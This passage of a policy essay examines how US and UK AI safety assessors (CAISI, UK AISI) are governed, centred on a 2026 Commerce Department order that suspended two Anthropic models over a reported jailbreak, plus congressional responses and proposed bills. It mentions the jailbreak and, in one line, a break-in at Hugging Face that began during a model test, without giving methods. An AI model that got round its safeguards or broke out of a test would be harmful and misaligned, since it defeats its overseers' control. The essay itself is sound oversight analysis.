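Several of its leaders represent interests that an independent assessor would need to keep at a distance. American intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. Michael's job is to keep the military ahead in technology. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. This membership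 is acceptable for a group that coordinates policy, which has to weigh several interests, but it would be bad for a group that judged the risks itself.

The two roles may already be mixing. After the meeting with the accord's signatories on 3 December, the White House said that officials and companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" of recent AI discoveries concerning cryptography. CNA reported that both groups agreed the discoveries did not present an immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be right, but companies with an interest in a reassuring assessment should not help the government announce it.

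Clayton has pointed to finance as an example to follow, because the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he used to chair, worked out risk models with the industry. But in 2004 the SEC also began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. By the end of September 2008 all five banks in the programme had failed, agreed to a sale or become a different kind of bank. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman at the time, ended the programme and concluded that voluntary regulation did not work.

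### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government's most drastic action against a frontier model so far gives some evidence of how much an assessor's findings matter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

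The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. According to a letter from five senators, it seems to have involved a narrow jailbreak (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The warning apparently came from Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, but Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify removing access so broadly. Amazon's interests were mixed, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models but also develops its own.

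The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes the real process as a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic switched it off, and Fall received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. On the Monday after the order, he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

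The conditions for lifting the restriction changed a good deal within two weeks. White House officials first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. Four days later it lifted the restriction completely. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak that prompted the order and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments.

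Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's findings supported any of these decisions. If CAISI had judged the jailbreak minor, it is hard to see why officials cut off users worldwide. If it had judged the jailbreak very dangerous, blocking it could have been enough, but then the earlier demand for perfect safeguards made little sense. Officials might also have had intelligence that someone planned to use the jailbreak, which CAISI's tests would not have revealed.

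CAISI's small role doesn't prove that anyone acted wrongly, because someone other than the tester should usually make the decision, and officials may have to act on a serious warning before the tests are complete. But a test is worth running only if some possible result would change what people do. Nobody has shown that any result from CAISI would have changed the decision of 12 June or brought forward the one of 30 June.

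Similarly, OpenAI had not planned to restrict access to GPT-5.6 but agreed to do so at the White House's request, after consulting two White House offices. CAISI was again only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. Dean Ball, the main author of the president's AI Action Plan, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". He was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in the matter, but he also knew the administration well.

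### Nine questions from five senators

A bipartisan group of four House members soon asked Lutnick to explain the order's legal basis. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, lost access to the models and sued the government. Such lawsuits are difficult because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. A company can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress granted.

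On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent nine questions to six senior officials. They accepted that the administration might have been responding to a real danger, but objected to standards that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". Among other things, they wanted to know:

- which officials and agencies evaluate a model's risk and which of them make the decision, including the roles of CAISI and the NSA;
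- whether outside experts can take part in designing the benchmark;
- how a company can submit technical evidence, appeal or have a restriction lifted;
- how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger;
- how the government records changes to a model that it has asked a company to make informally.

The last question matters for every other kind of oversight, because an inspector general or a judge can't review an informal request that nobody wrote down. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Answering that way would at least have made officials decide which parts of their reasoning had to stay secret.

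The senators also worried that sudden restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the order. Many things move share prices, so this is weak evidence that customers switched, but some would probably hesitate to rely on a product that could be withdrawn without warning.

### Four remedies and the Slaughter ruling

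Congress could give CAISI a permanent legal mandate, move it out of NIST, give its director a fixed term, or make officials respond to its findings. These remedies would have made different amounts of difference in 2026:

| Remedy | Could the White House still have removed Burns? | Would officials have had to respond to CAISI's findings in June? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate for CAISI | Yes | No |
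| Move to another part of government | Yes | No |
| Fixed term for the director | Yes, unless the law also limited dismissal | No |
| Limits on dismissal | Possibly not, if the courts upheld them | No |
| Duty to respond to findings | Yes | Yes |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has made the main case for a legal mandate. In January he said it was unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency" (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). A mandate would make it harder for a future president to close CAISI. It might also help CAISI recruit staff, because the office would seem more likely to last, but it would not guarantee the office any influence.

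Moving CAISI could bring it closer to the people who make decisions or further from those who promote the industry. The events of June suggest that closeness on an organisation chart gives an assessor little influence by itself. CAISI was already in the department that imposed the restriction, and its findings still seem to have had little effect.

A fixed term alone doesn't prevent dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. To protect a director properly, Congress would have to limit the grounds for removal. The Supreme Court made that much harder in June 2026 with *Trump v. Slaughter*. By six votes to three, it upheld Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission and overturned 90 years of precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission "unquestionably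 exercises executive power" and must therefore answer to the president.

A body that licensed developers or blocked releases would clearly exercise such power too. A body that only tested models and reported the results would have a better argument for protection, because it would give no orders, but the courts might not accept that argument. This is another reason to separate assessing a danger from deciding what to do about it.

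Congress could also avoid the problem by having its own assessor. The Government Accountability Office belongs to the legislative branch, and its head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. A similar office could test AI models, though it would still need access to them and to the executive branch's intelligence. Answering to Congress has risks too. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from the 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it.

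The duty to respond would be the easiest of these remedies to adopt, and American law already contains examples. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't change the rules. When it makes a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for any refusal. The energy secretary must likewise publicly accept or reject the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendations on the safety of nuclear weapons facilities. This second example is particularly useful for AI because much of the board's work involves classified information.

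A similar law for AI might require the commerce secretary to publish a short statement within seven days of restricting a model. It would cover what CAISI had found, what the government had decided and, if the two differed, why. Secret details could go to the congressional intelligence committees. Officials could still make a bad decision or write an evasive statement, but they would have to put a reason on record, and CAISI's staff could tell a committee if the statement misrepresented their findings.

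Such a duty works only while the assessor can make findings. A president could leave the director's job empty or appoint someone who would not report anything awkward. In 2025 Trump dismissed the transportation board's vice chairman, whom the law was supposed to protect. It would therefore be safer to combine the duty with a legal mandate and some congressional control over who leads the office.

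### The bills after the November elections

In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the bill that would make large developers hire licensed auditors. The bill would also establish CAISI in law and move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. States could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. Transformer reports that this provision left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats thought it too broad.

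The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. The House Science Committee unanimously supported the AI Security and Innovation Act, which carries the provisions on CAISI and calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority. But none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that in late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027.

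He was short of time because the Democrats had won both chambers. They will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But they will not be able to override a presidential veto on their own, because that takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

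Oversight could therefore change sooner than the law. Until January the Democrats can do little more than write letters, which officials may ignore. As committee chairs they will be able to issue subpoenas. Warner, one of the five senators who asked about the June restriction, may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). He could then ask to see the classified evidence behind the restriction.

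The new Congress will also have to decide who may stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, another part of the original package, would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model or use of it if either posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". This would give an action like June's a clearer legal basis. Congress could also add a requirement to obtain and respond to CAISI's findings. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte.

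A bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. An assessor could therefore find a serious danger in a company's internal work that nobody has the power to act on under this bill.

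### UK AISI and Parliament

UK AISI has no statute of its own either. It is part of a government department, so ministers could narrow its work, merge it with another office or close it without an act of Parliament. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, planned legislation to make it a body at arm's length from the government, but it remains inside the department.

Parliament can question ministers and officials about the institute, and the National Audit Office can examine its spending. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee said it was concerned that some developers had not given the institute access to their models. It asked the next government to name those developers and publish their reasons. The committee could raise the issue publicly, but it could not make the companies cooperate. Civil servants speak for their ministers before such committees, so a tester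 who disagreed with a minister could not easily say so.

Secrecy weakens British oversight in similar ways. The freedom-of-information law exempts anything that GCHQ supplied or that relates to GCHQ. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material, but the prime minister can stop it from publishing parts of that material. Boris Johnson did not clear the committee's report on Russia before the 2019 general election, and it was not published until July 2020. The committee mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, so it may give little attention to UK AISI's classified work. The science committee has no routine access to classified material.

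Yet UK AISI appears to have more influence in the British government than CAISI has in the American one. Transformer notes that UK AISI's work feeds into regulation and that the institute cooperates closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. An assessor evidently doesn't need a statute to have influence. But the British government has not had to decide whether to shut down a leading British model the way Washington shut down Anthropic's, so nobody knows how much influence the institute would keep in a dispute where ministers had more to lose.
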